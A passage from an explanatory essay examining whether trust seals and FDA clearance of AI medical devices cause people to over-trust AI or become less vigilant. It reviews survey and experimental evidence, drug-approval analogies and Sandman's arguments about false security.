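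Other studies found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Explained or Certified?* (Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues, 2025) examined both seals and explanations of how an AI reaches its answers. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, neither significantly increased trust in the system, alone or in combination.

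The issuer's reputation may explain part of the disagreement. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, who wanted the label to come from an independent body with no financial ties to the companies it certifies. Approval from a government agency that people have known for decades could influence them more than a new private seal, so the studies that found no effect may not apply to official approvals. None of these experiments tested an official approval of an AI product.

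### Whether people trust a mark too much

Researchers can't show that people trust a mark too much unless they know how much trust it deserves. Most label experiments use imaginary products, so they can't establish this. A nine-point increase in trust may be too large, too small or about right. Researchers also can't compare it directly with the increase from 80% to 81% that an uninformative pass justified in the opening section, because a trust rating is not a probability.

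The Swiss study gives some indirect evidence. The label's criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and "reliability" includes keeping the service running. Interviewees noticed that the label did not cover how often the AI was right, and some feared it could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees thought the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected from its name.

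In the survey, 214 people said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had the label, but only 167 agreed that the label addressed their concerns. At least 47 people, or 16% of the sample, were thus more willing to accept the AI's decisions but did not agree that the label addressed their concerns. They were not necessarily mistaken, since a label that resolves one of a person's three concerns is still useful.

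A 2026 study came closer to a direct test. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people worked online with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. The system was reliable for some participants and unreliable for others, and either version could come with a certificate, so the certificate was uninformative by design. Before they used the system, people still trusted it more if it was certified, with an average rating of 3.53 against 3.19. Their trust was understandable because they couldn't have known that unreliable systems had certificates too, but most people who rely on an inspection are in the same position.

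Once people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust, which depended mainly on how well the system worked. When a certified system performed badly, people were more disappointed than when an uncertified one did, which lowered their trust further. Participants must therefore have been able to notice mistakes. Doctors and bank staff often cannot notice a missed tumour or a wrongly refused loan, so their initial trust might last much longer than it did in this study.

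The clearest evidence of excessive trust comes from an older regime, the approval of prescription drugs, where researchers can compare what people believe with what the rules require. According to slides published by the National Academies, approval means the FDA believes a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, not that the benefits are large or that all serious side effects are known. In 2011 Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults. About four in ten wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and one in four that it allows only drugs without serious side effects, according to CBS News' *Puzzling pills*.

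Such beliefs also seem to affect what people say they would do in hypothetical situations. In an experiment by Cherla, published by the London School of Economics, 67.4% of participants were initially willing to take a new cancer drug, but only 57.3% were willing after learning of a gap in the evidence for it. Willingness fell most, by 14.6 percentage points, when participants learned that the FDA had approved the drug based on an unvalidated substitute measure, such as a laboratory result that might not predict longer life.

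The same people answered twice, as in the Swiss study, so some may have changed their answer because they thought they were expected to. But willingness fell in only four of the five versions of the experiment, which suggests that people were not simply reacting to any bad news.

These findings probably apply to AI devices in some form, but nobody seems to have asked doctors or hospital buyers what they think clearance of an AI device means. The mistake could be larger than with drugs, because many people may not know that the 510(k) route exists. Almost all the cancer patients in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew that it has different routes for doing so. Some patients assumed that an approved drug was "better than the standard of care". Doctors and buyers may be better informed than patients, and a hospital's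 radiologists can read a device's public summary.

### Clearance as a passport

Evidence of what people do would be more convincing than ratings and surveys, which only record what they say. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that FDA clearance often works as a "de facto passport" for selling AI medical devices abroad, and that developers use it to market products in poorer countries, where regulators often lack the means to assess AI themselves. This leads to distribution shift, because a model trained on American patients is then used on people with different diseases, in hospitals with different equipment.

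This is plausible, but Abulibdeh and colleagues do not count how many countries accept clearance or how many products have entered a market that way. Their source for the practice is a 2020 database of AI devices with FDA authorisation. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* repeats the phrase, then adds in a footnote, also without evidence, that this has been "maybe not so much" the case in the last few years.

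Abulibdeh and colleagues' main example is also weak. They describe IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as cleared in the United States. But the two studies they cite are about its agreement with doctors, and it is doubtful whether the FDA ever cleared it. The program's advice matched that of experts in only 12% of gastric cancer cases in China and 33% of cases in Denmark, though this low agreement could partly reflect differences in how countries treat cancer.

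They also state that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. If so, insurers are using clearance in place of other evidence, but that does not prove they overestimate what it shows. An insurer may know how little clearance establishes and still use it because it is a convenient legal threshold. A health ministry with three reviewers may also know this and accept the FDA's decision because its only alternative is no review at all.

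Hospitals can also adopt a weak product for other reasons. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. They don't say that the model had FDA clearance, so the case shows that hospitals may buy a product without adequate local tests, but not that a regulator's mark persuaded them to. It seems to be unknown how many hospitals skip such tests because a product is cleared.

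### Whether people become less careful

Warnings about a "false sense of security" are common, but the people who give them often have another motive. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant who collected examples for decades, argues in *False Sense of Security* (2018) that experts use the phrase against precautions they already dislike and almost never against those they recommend. In 2014, for instance, California repealed a rule requiring food workers to wear gloves, on the grounds that gloves could make them careless. Health officials often warn that masks give people false confidence about flu, yet many hospitals make staff who refuse the flu vaccine wear masks.

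This objection also applies to critics of AI inspections. Someone who thinks the FDA demands too little evidence has a reason to say that clearance makes doctors less careful, and should have to show that it does.

A precaution can also make people more careful. Sandman describes two opposing effects. A precaution makes people feel safer, so they see less need for others. But it can also convince them that the risk is serious, and because people like to act consistently, they may then take more precautions. People who get a flu vaccine every year, for example, also take more of the other recommended precautions against flu. This second effect is probably weaker when a regulator acts on people's behalf, because they have made no choice to be consistent with, though Sandman thinks it can still occur.

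His best evidence for carelessness is a 2017 study of healthcare workers who had a flu-like illness. Of the vaccinated workers, 45% went to work while ill, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated workers. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the researchers did not assign the vaccine at random, and the two groups may have had different jobs or sick pay. Vaccinated workers with a cough are also somewhat less likely to have flu, so part of the difference could reflect sound reasoning.

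For AI, the study of bacterial infestations offers the most direct evidence. Before using the system, participants with a certified version rated their own vigilance at 3.67 on average, about 5% lower than the 3.87 average for the others. The difference faded with use, as did the effect on trust. These ratings measure how watchful people felt, which may differ from how often they checked the AI's answers.

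The study's findings on behaviour point the other way. With unreliable systems, certification led people to follow correct advice more often, and OwnYourAI presents this as better judgement about when to rely on the AI. But people who followed all advice more readily would also follow correct advice more often. To show that certification improved judgement, one would also need to know whether people followed wrong advice more often.

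Ariane 501 is still a better-documented example of a dropped precaution than anything in these studies. An earlier qualification helped to justify skipping a test, and the inquiry board could establish this because it had access to the project's records. Researchers could look for the same pattern in the minutes of hospital purchasing committees, checking whether committees that discuss a product's clearance are less likely to ask for a local test. They could also compare how long radiologists spend on the unmarked parts of a scan when they believe the software is cleared and when they believe it is experimental.

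Sandman expects false security to do the most harm when a danger is serious and every available precaution is weak, because people then need several precautions at once. He advises being frank about how well each one works. He reports an informal trial at a hotel in Malaysia, where some staff heard enthusiastic claims about hand-washing as protection against bird flu and others heard that it was "not all that great" but the best protection available. The second group planned to wash their hands more than the first, though Sandman admits that this proves little.

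The drug study by Schwartz and Woloshin provides stronger support because it was a national randomised trial. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that brief explanations of what was uncertain about a drug's benefits or safety led people to make better choices. Explanations that only stated the uncertainty worked as well as those that also advised people what to do. A regulator could try adding a sentence or two beside an AI device's clearance to say what nobody has yet tested.
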